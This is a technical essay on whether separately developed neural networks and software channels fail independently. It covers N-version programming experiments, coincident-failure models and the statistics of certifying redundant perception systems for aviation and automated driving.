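Both Mobileye channels also use the same model of safe driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, to determine which situations are dangerous. The model calculates a safe following distance from assumptions such as how hard the car in front might brake. If one of these assumptions is too optimistic, both channels can measure the distance correctly and still classify it as safe when it is too short.

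A map can introduce the same kind of link. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a detailed road map to convert positions in a flat camera image into positions in three dimensions. In their example of how a small error can mislead a car, the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a vehicle has stopped 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking immediately at 3 metres per second squared or more if the vehicle is in its lane, but need not brake hard if the vehicle is 5 metres to one side. If roadworks have moved the lanes and both channels use an outdated map to assign vehicles to lanes, both may place the stopped vehicle beside the road.

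Channels can share errors through their training data even when their sensors have nothing in common. Mobility Engineering Tech reports that Mobileye and Volkswagen use data from the ID. Buzz AD's cameras, lidars and radars to help establish the correct answers, or ground truth. Combining sensors can produce better labels than any one sensor could. But if developers use lidar to label the camera images, an object that the lidar always misses will also be missing from the camera's labels, and the camera network may learn to ignore it.

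Unusual objects also test the argument from physics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention a mattress that has fallen from a truck. A camera network trained mainly on vehicles and people may not recognise it, and foam reflects radar waves weakly. A lidar can measure its shape, but a lidar network that reports only familiar kinds of object may ignore those measurements. A conventional lidar check for any solid obstacle would reduce this risk, and the two channels would then differ in method as well as in sensors.

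The argument also depends on the car keeping all its sensors. A manufacturer that removes radar and lidar to save money is left with several cameras that respond to the same light. Mobileye sells its camera channel without the radar and lidar channel in SuperVision, a driver-assistance system in which the driver remains responsible for noticing what the cameras miss. If a manufacturer later removed the driver's role as well, it could not rely on tests of the two-channel design.

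Mobileye presents being able to test each channel separately as an advantage when its software changes, but testing an updated camera channel alone would not reveal whether it now shares more errors with the radar-lidar channel.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend independence by reasoning about how sensors work, and Weast assumes it in the calculation. Neither paper reports how often real channels failed together on the same road, nor do Mobileye's descriptions of True Redundancy. The physical argument gives good reason to expect a camera and a radar to fail together less often than two cameras, but it does not establish the value of $c$, on which the reduction in testing depends.

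## Whether separately built networks fail on the same inputs

The disagreement over credit for using two networks starts with how often separately built channels fail together. Supporters of credit expect such failures to be rare, but EASA will not lower an assurance level based on that expectation. Software engineers had much the same argument about ordinary programs in the 1980s, and the resulting experiments and mathematics also apply to networks.

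### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Early supporters of N-version programming assumed that programmers who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from one specification. The program was for an imaginary missile defence system and had to determine from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor.

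The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out mistakes that several students had made. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The 27 programs were reliable, averaging about 700 failures per million inputs, and six never failed. If they had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson recorded, more than one would have failed on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

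A shared classroom cannot explain the coincident failures either. One of the Virginia programs failed on 71 inputs, and two of the Irvine programs each failed on all 71. If the failures had been independent, the Virginia program would probably not have shared even one failing input with either of them.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and other students forgot one of the two. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed the errors on gaps in the students' mathematics. When they asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

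### The dispute, and what diversity still achieved

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did several former students. They called the programming process casual and the acceptance tests inadequate. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages and rarely made identical mistakes.

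Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted matching faults in the code, whereas a voter compares only outputs. Two programs can fail on the same input because of mistakes that look unrelated and are in different parts of the code. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA project had tested this, using 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, was among the researchers who reached that result.

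The critics had a stronger argument about program quality. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compared the main experiments. In NASA's experiment, an average group of three programs using a majority vote failed only four times less often than a single program. A later experiment by Rockwell and a university team controlled questions about the specification more tightly and tested the programs harder. Its average group failed 13 times less often than a single program, or 58 times less often counting the voter's ability to correct errors. Bishop attributed most of the difference between the experiments to better programs with fewer shared faults.

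Diversity also helped in Knight and Leveson's own experiment, where the average failure rate fell from about 700 per million for one program to about 40 per million for a vote among three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that the results varied widely and some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers, in which a second program masked about 70% of the first one's failures. A second version therefore usually helps, but nobody can predict by how much for a given pair.

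Bishop suspects that the missile task was close to a worst case because of an effect called error masking. Suppose two programs each raise an alarm if any of several conditions holds. When one condition holds, the alarm is right even if the program has misjudged the others, so a mistake about one condition shows only when all the others are false. If that is so for 1% of inputs, the visible failures of both programs fall within that 1% and coincide 100 times as often as independent failures would, even if the internal mistakes are unrelated. The missile task contained many steps that combined conditions in this way.

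### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why programs can fail on the same inputs even when no team copied another. They imagine all the teams that a manufacturer might have hired, and define the difficulty $q(x)$ of an input $x$ as the proportion of those teams whose program would fail on it.

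The manufacturer picks two teams at random. For any one input, the choice of the first team has no bearing on the second, so both programs fail with probability $q(x)^2$. In service, though, nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of $q(x)^2$ over all inputs:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(q).$$

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their developers never had any contact. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

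The same reasoning applies to networks. Suppose each network has a 10% chance of failing on any of the hardest 1% of images and never fails on the rest, so it fails on one image in 1,000 overall. Two networks both fail on a hard image with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and 1% of images are hard, so they fail together on one image in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all images, they would fail together on one in a million. Three networks would all fail together on one image in 100,000, compared with one in a billion under independence.

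The result depends heavily on how concentrated the difficulty is. In each row of this table, a single network fails once in 1,000 images.

| Share of images that are hard | Chance of failure on a hard image | Both networks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | once in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | once in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | once in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | once in 1,000 |

All four cases give the same average, so testing one network cannot distinguish them. Real collections of images probably mix several of these cases. If every network fails on the same one image in 20,000, they will all fail together at least that often, however many networks are used.

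Littlewood and colleagues point out that to estimate $q(x)$, a manufacturer would need many separately written programs, which no project can pay for. With networks, an engineer can train fifty on the same data without hiring fifty teams. Testing them would show which images are hard for networks built that way, but not whether the same images are hard for networks built differently.

### Forcing the networks to differ

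Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to work by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, $q_A$ or $q_B$, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q_A]\,E[q_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(q_A, q_B).$$

If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the covariance can be negative, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. In a small example Bishop reports from a reactor protection project, one program had a fault that could only turn a 0 into a 1, and the matching fault in the other could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two never failed together.

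Suppose that network A has trouble with the 1% of images taken into a low sun, and network B with a different 1%, taken in fog. Each fails on one image in 1,000, but they never fail on the same one. If instead half of A's hard images are also hard for B, both fail together on one image in 20,000. That is half the rate for two networks of the same kind, but 50 times the rate if their failures were independent. To reach the independent rate of one in a million, the two sets of hard images could have no more than 1% of their members in common. Multiplying the failure rates is therefore justified only if the difference in method leaves the networks with almost no hard images in common.

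Building the second network by a different method can increase joint failures if that method is less accurate. Suppose a second network built by the same method as network A would misread a tenth of the images that A misreads, while network B, built by a different method, misreads a fifth of them. A and B then fail together twice as often as two networks built by A's method, however much the two methods differ.

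The covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. Littlewood and colleagues know of one experiment in which it was negative, but they describe that experiment as rather contrived and conclude that nobody can currently justify assuming a negative value in a real project. They are just as cautious about systems whose channels use different sensors. These protect well against a broken sensor, but the developers of both channels may still find the same situations hard to program for.

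### What two networks can share

Two separately built networks can fail on the same input because the scene is difficult or because the two projects have something in common. Keeping the teams apart removes only some of these causes.

| What the networks share | How both could fail | Whether separate teams remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Neither has to detect a sign that has fallen over | No |
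| Operational design domain | It leaves out wet runways at dusk | No |
| Training images | Neither set includes a runway under snow | Only if each team chooses its own, and the gaps happen to differ |
| Labels | The labelling rules skip partly hidden signs | Slips, yes; a shared rule, no |
| Pretrained weights | Both start from features that respond poorly to faint edges | Only if the teams start from different sources |
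| Sensor | Dirt covers the lens | No |
| The scene | The sign is too faint in the image | No |

Experiments with programs indicate how much a shared specification can matter. Bishop describes a German project in which three teams wrote software for shutting down a reactor. The specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the teams' own mistakes but left most of the shared ones, probably because testers rely on the same specification. Network developers face a similar problem if they draw their test images from the same operational design domain as their training images.

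In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program under good quality control. The researchers compared the finished programs and traced every remaining fault to an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. The teams had not all filled these gaps in the same way, so five of the faults appeared in only one program, and two were each shared by two programs. A second team therefore gives some protection even against a poor specification, as long as the teams fill its gaps differently.

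A long specification also links separately written programs through the questions teams ask about it. In NASA's experiment, each team asked an average of 150 questions about the requirements. Similar exchanges led Boeing to give up separate programs for the 777. Teams that train networks can work from a shorter description, but they may start from the same pretrained weights, whereas programmers in the 1980s did not start from a shared, partly finished program.

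*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions, provides some evidence of how strong that link can be. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The figure was 97% for two of Meta's models, one of which was apparently built on a close relative of the other and extended to handle images. Further training of both models had hardly changed which wrong answers they gave. These are language tasks, and a backbone for finding runways might retain less from pretraining after further training. But a manufacturer who wants credit for two networks with the same pretrained backbone would have to show that it does.

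### Early experiments with networks

Researchers were slow to ask whether separately built networks fail on the same inputs. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on defending against common-cause failures. In the same year, Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba proposed two measures for groups of image classifiers. Coverage is the share of images that at least one network classifies correctly, and certainty is the share that all of them classify correctly. The share on which every network fails is 1 minus coverage.

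Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, experimented with networks that read handwritten digits. They used two kinds, fully connected and convolutional, each in versions that stored numbers with different precision. In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before it. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, which suits pictures better. They trained the networks on the same 60,000 images and compared pairs of them on 10,000 others. Individually, the fully connected networks misread about 1.5% of the digits and the convolutional ones about 0.4%.

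| Pair | Both gave the same wrong digit | The two disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| One of each kind | 0.17% to 0.25% | 1.44% to 1.58% |
| Two convolutional | 0.21% to 0.25% | 0.30% to 0.46% |

If a fully connected and a convolutional network had failed independently, they would have been wrong together on less than 0.01% of the digits. They chose the same wrong digit at about 30 times that rate, which excludes cases in which they chose different wrong digits. Comparing their outputs failed to detect roughly half of the convolutional network's errors.

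The mixed pairs differed more in design than the pairs of convolutional networks, but did hardly any better. They had about as many shared errors and disagreed at least three times as often, because the weaker network produced so many false alarms. Each pair had only 17 to 25 shared errors, so small differences between pairs mean little. Some of those digits may also be so badly written that the "correct" label is debatable, in which case no network could have helped.

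Doran and Reif also trained two identical convolutional networks on separate halves of the data. Adding their outputs gave about the same accuracy as one network trained on all the data. Doran and Reif did not report how often the two networks failed on the same inputs, so the experiment does not show whether training on separate data makes errors more independent.

They had more success changing the input. One network misread 11 images of the digit 8 but recognised all of them after they were rotated by a suitable angle. In service, nobody would know which angle to trust. Littlewood and colleagues mention a similar trial on Knight and Leveson's programs, in which researchers altered a failing input slightly and ran the same program again. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time.

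### Seven detectors in a simulated town

The most useful measurements so far come from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which tested seven object detectors on 2,000 images from Carla, a driving simulator that supplies the true position of every object. Three of the detectors are small YOLO models. The other four, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD, have different designs. For each image, Nagao and Machida calculated the share of objects that every detector in a group got wrong, either by missing a real object or by reporting one that was not there, and then averaged the shares over all images.

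| Arrangement | Wrong for every member |
|---|---|
| One YOLOv8n | 19.4% |
| The same detector with two cameras | 15.5% |
| The same detector with five cameras | 9.7% |
| Two YOLO detectors | 14.5% to 15.6% |
| SSD and a YOLO detector | 14.2% to 15.8% |
| Any other pair | 7.1% to 12.0% |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD | 5.4% |
| Five different designs | 4.4% |

A second member of the YOLO family corrected only about a quarter of YOLOv8n's errors, while FCOS, which has a different design, corrected about 60%. Changing the design therefore reduced coincident failures, in the best cases to half the rate for two related networks, or lower.

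The results for SSD count against judging dissimilarity from design documents. A reviewer would probably accept SSD and a YOLO detector as dissimilar because they have different origins and backbones, but the pair performed no better than two YOLOs. Yet SSD and FCOS made the best pair of all 21. A reviewer could not have predicted this from descriptions of the three designs. The Runway Sign Classifier's pairing of a YOLO network with a two-stage detector remains untested, because none of the seven detectors is two-stage.

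Even the good pairs did not fail independently. YOLOv8n and FCOS were each wrong about 17% of the time on average, so independent errors would have coincided on about 3% of objects, but their errors actually coincided on 7.8%. The errors of two YOLO detectors coincided about four times as often as independence predicts. These ratios are lower than the factor of 30 for handwritten digits partly because the detectors' higher error rates limit them. When a detector is wrong a fifth of the time, its errors cannot coincide with another's more than five times as often as independence predicts. A detector good enough for an aircraft would have far fewer errors, so the ratio could be far higher.

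Adding cameras helped less than adding detector designs. The five cameras sat 30 centimetres apart, so they captured nearly the same scene in the same light. Together they left about as many shared errors as YOLOv8n and RT-DETR did with one camera. When Nagao and Machida merged the cameras' detections by simple voting rules, the usual accuracy score fell below that of the centre camera alone, since objects can be hidden or shifted in the outer views. Combining different designs gave a small gain at best, with a vote among four detectors scoring 0.609, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector.

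That gain is small because a system has to determine which detector is right. At least one of YOLOv8n and FCOS was correct for 92% of objects, but both were correct for only 73%. For the 19% where only one was correct, a monitor would detect the disagreement but couldn't resolve it. Some of these disagreements were false detections by one network, which a monitor could usefully block. Others were real objects that only one network found, which the monitor would suppress. Two YOLO detectors disagree on only about 9% to 10% of objects, so they would interrupt the system about half as often and miss more.

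The study covers one simulated town and fairly weak detectors. It varies the design and the camera position, which leaves most of the shared causes in the table untested. No experiment here isolates the effect of separate labels, separately chosen images, different pretrained weights or a second type of sensor, although supporters of the credit rely on all four.

### Bad conditions and better models

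*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models that failures overlap more as inputs get worse. It describes tests of 14 models that combine text with images and other inputs. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of examples that both failed by the number that at least one failed. This ratio averaged 0.17 on clean inputs, 0.42 when they severely corrupted the text and images, and 0.49 when they also corrupted a third kind of input. The number of examples that at least ten models failed rose from 17 to 122.

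Part of that rise would have occurred even if the models failed independently. Two such models that each fail a tenth of the time overlap by about 5% on this measure, and two that each fail half the time overlap by a third. But the number of examples that nearly every model fails also grew, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when some inputs become much harder than others. For a camera on an aircraft, the harder inputs would be images taken in fog or glare, when the second network is most needed.

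Different image processing does not always help either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models that answer questions about pictures were confidently wrong in the same way, although each had its own image-processing component. In the pairs studied, joint errors were most common where both models' answers barely depended on the picture. The models may have been guessing from what such pictures usually contain. A runway finder has no language component to guess with, but it could learn a comparable habit, such as expecting the runway in the middle of the image because it is usually there in training pictures. Two networks with separate but similar training sets could both learn this habit.

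Researchers who compare vision models often use a measure called error consistency, which allows for how accurate each one is:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

Two classifiers agree on an input when both are right or both are wrong. $\kappa$ compares their agreement with the amount expected if their errors were independent, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images, reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people, which it takes as a sign that people and machines still make quite different mistakes.

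For redundancy, even 0.15 is a lot. If two channels each fail at rate $p$, they fail together at a rate of

$$p^2 + \kappa\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\kappa = 0.15$, both systems fail together on about one in 6,600 inputs, 150 times the rate for independent failures. The earlier example, in which a network fails one time in ten on 1% of images, corresponds to a $\kappa$ of only 0.1. The benchmark's values come from images on which errors are common, and they might be lower for rare errors on ordinary images. Still, many of the same images are hard for both a person and a network, even though the two differ in almost everything, including how they learned to see.

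More accurate networks may not fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for other shared traits such as the developer. As with camera and radar channels, fixing the easy errors first may mean that a larger share of the remaining errors is common to all the models. In Bishop's comparison of programs, however, the most carefully developed ones had fewer shared faults as well as fewer faults overall. Their teams had deliberately looked for ambiguities in the specification, a cause of shared faults that they could read and correct. A network's developers can do the same for requirements and labels, but they may have nothing comparable to correct when images are simply hard to interpret.

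## How much evidence a claim of independence needs

The pairs of networks that researchers have measured failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, but nobody built those networks for aircraft. A manufacturer can reasonably argue that its own pair is better, and the certifier then has to decide what would prove it. The obvious test is to run both networks on many inputs and count how often they are wrong together.

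### Counting joint failures

Suppose two networks fail together on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance of seeing no joint failure in $n$ independent trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A manufacturer who runs $3/p$ trials without a joint failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the joint failure rate is below $p$. A claim of one in a million needs three million trials. If one joint failure turns up, the claim needs about $4.7/p$ trials instead.

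The same rule works for hours of operation. This table applies it to the FAA's limits, assuming a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Worst effect of a joint failure | Limit per flight hour | Hours needed without one | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | about five weeks |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

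Other faults can cause the same failure condition, so joint errors can account for only part of the limit, and a real test would have to be longer. The required test length still differs enormously between rows. A manufacturer who wants to replace one level C network with two at level D could collect the evidence, because the failure involved is major, but nobody could collect it for a catastrophic failure.

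In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center give the example of a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of catastrophic failure in a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at the same time until one failed would take an average of 114 years.

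Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by measuring the failure rate of each version of a program and multiplying the rates. Suppose three versions vote once a second and each fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about once in $10^8$ hours. If they are not, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred, and the individual failure rates do not narrow that range. Engineers therefore have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system because any joint failure is also a system failure.

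Butler and Finelli also warn that a long test can mislead. Suppose two versions fail together once in $10^7$ hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts. A team that tested them for 100 years would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and could wrongly conclude that they fail independently. Although experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable versions, they cannot prove it for very reliable ones.

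Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem by asking what an observer should believe after a faultless test. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure should expect the system to survive a further $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 faultless hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer must watch a billion faultless hours before the chance of another billion reaches 50%. Anyone who wants that confidence in less time has to start with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and needs other evidence to justify that belief.

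### Why a million images are not a million trials

A camera that takes ten images a second records three million in about 83 hours. That may not be enough to demonstrate a joint failure rate of one in a million, because consecutive images are often too similar to count as independent tests.

But the arithmetic requires independent trials, and consecutive images are nearly the same trial repeated. In a four-minute approach, the camera takes 2,400 images of the same runway in the same light. If both networks handle one image well, they will probably handle the next one well too, and if low sun makes them both fail, they will probably fail on hundreds of the images.

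Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If each approach contributes $m$ images, and the outcomes on any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, three million images are worth about 12,500 and support a joint failure rate of one in 4,000. If both networks either fail throughout an approach or succeed throughout it, the three million images are worth 1,250 trials, one for each approach, and support a rate of about one in 400.

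Counting approaches is safer than counting images. It also fits the hazard better, since a joint error on one image matters little if the software combines many images before acting. Even approaches are not fully separate trials, because 1,250 of them at ten airports in one summer cover only those airports' runways and include no snow.

A second problem is that the test images usually come from the same conditions as the training images, because network developers set aside part of their own collection for testing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that tests predict reliability in service only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs the system will receive there.

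Suppose 2% of approaches in service take place in fog, neither network's data collection includes fog, and the two networks fail together on 5% of foggy approaches. A manufacturer could test three million separate approaches from those collections without a joint failure and claim a rate below one in a million, but the rate in service would be one in a thousand. The test would miss these failures because its data has the same gap as both training sets, and a shared gap is a likely cause of joint failure.

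If the tests omit a fraction $w$ of the conditions met in service, the networks might fail together every time those conditions occur. The tests alone then cannot support a joint failure rate below $w$. To claim a rate of one in a million, the manufacturer would have to show that the tests omit less than a millionth of the conditions the aircraft will meet.

The reference answers used to mark a test can also have gaps. If the labelling rules skip half-hidden signs and both networks miss those signs, both are marked correct. Such gaps matter more with simulation because it makes large tests easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the reference answers now limit what a manufacturer can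 claim.

### Records of separate development

Certifiers of ordinary software have long known that testing cannot establish the failure rates they want. Littlewood and Strigini cite the aviation software standard, which set no numerical limits on software errors because no method of estimating them was trustworthy enough. The A320 entered service on this basis. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics and electrical systems at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that the authority could not completely verify the aircraft's software.

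Regulators accepted evidence about the developers' work instead. Littlewood and Strigini originally described this as adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". By 2011 they had a more precise account, in which reviews, tests and proofs are evidence that a program has no faults left (the literature calls this perfection), because they are meant to find and remove faults. They are not evidence that the program fails at some particular low rate.

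The distinction matters because a program without critical faults never fails, however long it runs. Someone with good reason to be 99% sure that a short program is perfect can expect it to run for decades, even though nobody has tested it for that long. The service record gives this reasoning some support. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that Airbus's flight-control systems have been used extensively, apparently with no critical failure where the software was diverse. They add that such experience takes years of operation to accumulate and is hard to quantify.

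The reasoning also applies to part of a learned component. An ordinary program loads the image, multiplies it by the weights and passes on the result, and good practice can remove faults in that program and mistakes in handling the data. But nobody expects the trained network itself to be perfect. Its developers measure an error rate and ask the certifier to accept it, so there is no claim of perfection for evidence to support.

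Records of separate development have a similar limit, because they do not show how often two networks fail together. The Runway Sign Classifier's requirements for different programming languages and different hardware protect against faults in the code and the processors, but not against misread images, because a network translated into another language still misreads the same ones. Separate data and separate labelling are more relevant, since they can remove causes of failure that two networks would otherwise share, but whether they did so for a particular pair can only be seen in the networks' behaviour. An assessor relying on the same records would have approved SSD and a YOLO detector, which failed together about as often as two YOLO detectors did.

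A company might instead point to its past successes. Suppose it had built ten pairs of networks by the same process, with separate teams and separate data, and had shown that all ten were independent enough. For an observer who starts with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next project also succeeds as

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts. Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the next pair is not independent enough. With no earlier pairs, the chance of success is one half. Even these figures assume that the new project resembles the old ones, and the same authors know of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

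### Separate teams with the same coding assistant

AI coding agents, which write and test programs from a written description, weaken this evidence further. Two companies with different staff, offices and managers can still give most of the programming to the same model.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the original acceptance test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs with overlapping failures included ones written by different agents and in different languages. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the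 specification.

Voting still reduced failures by a factor of roughly three on average. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs and a group of three on 131, and about two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. That reduction is worth having, but it is far smaller than multiplying failure rates would suggest.

The choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 contest problems. Votes among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. They also inspected the faulty code by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often shared an underlying mistake.

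Using another supplier's model is not a reliable remedy. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) measured how many of 46 deliberately planted faults were found by different tests of three small services written by an agent. The agent's own tests found 85% on average. Tests from a fresh session of the same model, which had not seen the agent's conversation or tests, found 95%, while tests from another provider's model found 85%. The study compared only one pair of models, and the other provider's model may simply have been worse at testing. Still, a certifier who looked only at the suppliers' names would have wrongly expected that model to find more faults than the fresh session.

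For neural networks, a coding agent might write the scripts that select training images, convert coordinates and generate artificial fog. If two companies' agents misread a requirement in the same way, both training sets could have the same defect, even if the companies shared no files. Certifiers could ask each team to record which models it used, and treat a shared model like a shared compiler in common mode analysis. The comparison is imperfect because different suppliers' models may have learned from much of the same text, which project records would not show.

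### A channel that may be perfect

One argument for a small failure probability does not require measuring joint failures. It came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two reactor shutdown systems. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

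Littlewood and Rushby call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could make it fail. The reactor stays running when it should stop only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

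$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \, p_B.$$

Hard demands normally make this kind of multiplication invalid. It is valid here because B either has a fault or does not before any demand arrives, so a demand hard enough to make A fail cannot also put a fault into B. With $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$, the bound is $10^{-5}$.

An assessor must also allow for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby reserve a probability $C$ for these and assume that the system then always fails, which gives a total of about

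$$C + p_A \, p_B.$$

They suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common causes. The total in the example is then $2 \times 10^{-5}$. If better engineering cut both $p_A$ and $p_B$ to $10^{-4}$, their product would shrink to $10^{-8}$, but the total would stay at about $10^{-5}$. Doubts about what the channels share limit how low the total can go, even with a nearly perfect channel.

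The argument is of little use for a pair of networks. If B is a second network whose developers already have a list of images it misreads, it is certainly imperfect, so $p_B = 1$ and the bound becomes $p_A$, the failure rate of the first network alone. The second network may still catch many errors, but the certifier would have to measure the joint failures to learn how many. In the later paper *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues again restrict the simple product to cases where B is simple enough that it could be perfect.

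However, a network can serve as A, with a short verified program as B. Littlewood and Rushby extend their argument to aircraft monitors of this kind and offer it as a formal basis for aviation's rule that a level C channel and a level A monitor can together serve a level A function. In their view, the work that goes into a level A program is best understood as evidence that the program is perfect.

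A perfect monitor is perfect only at checking the property its designers chose. Suppose a network misplaces the runway on one approach in 1,000, and a geometric check is able to detect 90% of those errors if its code is right. With a 1% chance that the code is imperfect, the undetected errors amount to at most

$$10^{-4} + (9 \times 10^{-4}) \times 10^{-2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}.$$

Nearly all of that comes from errors the check could not detect. More work on the code would barely change the result, but a check that covered more kinds of error would change it.

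Littlewood and Rushby describe a May 1997 incident in which an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly. A monitor, working as designed, treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The roll rates were real, and the reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

### Partial credit, shadow operation and hard cases

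Regulators could also choose something between full credit and none.

The compromise that needs the least evidence is to assume that a fixed share of each network's failures also affects the other, as engineers do for hardware with the beta factor. If each network fails on one approach in 1,000 and the regulator assumes a share of 10%, the manufacturer may claim one joint failure in 10,000 approaches. The regulator would have to set the share and list what the two networks must not have in common, and the manufacturer would have to measure each network's failure rate.

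The available measurements suggest that 10% is too generous. In Nagao and Machida's tests, the best partner for YOLOv8n still left about 40% of YOLOv8n's errors uncorrected, and comparing one digit reader with another missed roughly half of the better reader's errors. A cautious regulator might therefore assume that adding a second network would only halve the rate of undetected errors. Adjacent rows in the FAA's severity table differ by a factor of 100, so it would be hard to argue that a factor of two justifies a whole level.

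The share may also grow as developers correct the errors that affect only one network. A fixed minimum like Littlewood and Rushby's $C$ would handle this better, because the claimed joint failure rate could not fall below it however good each network became. Either figure would be a judgement that the regulator could not show to be right for a new pair.

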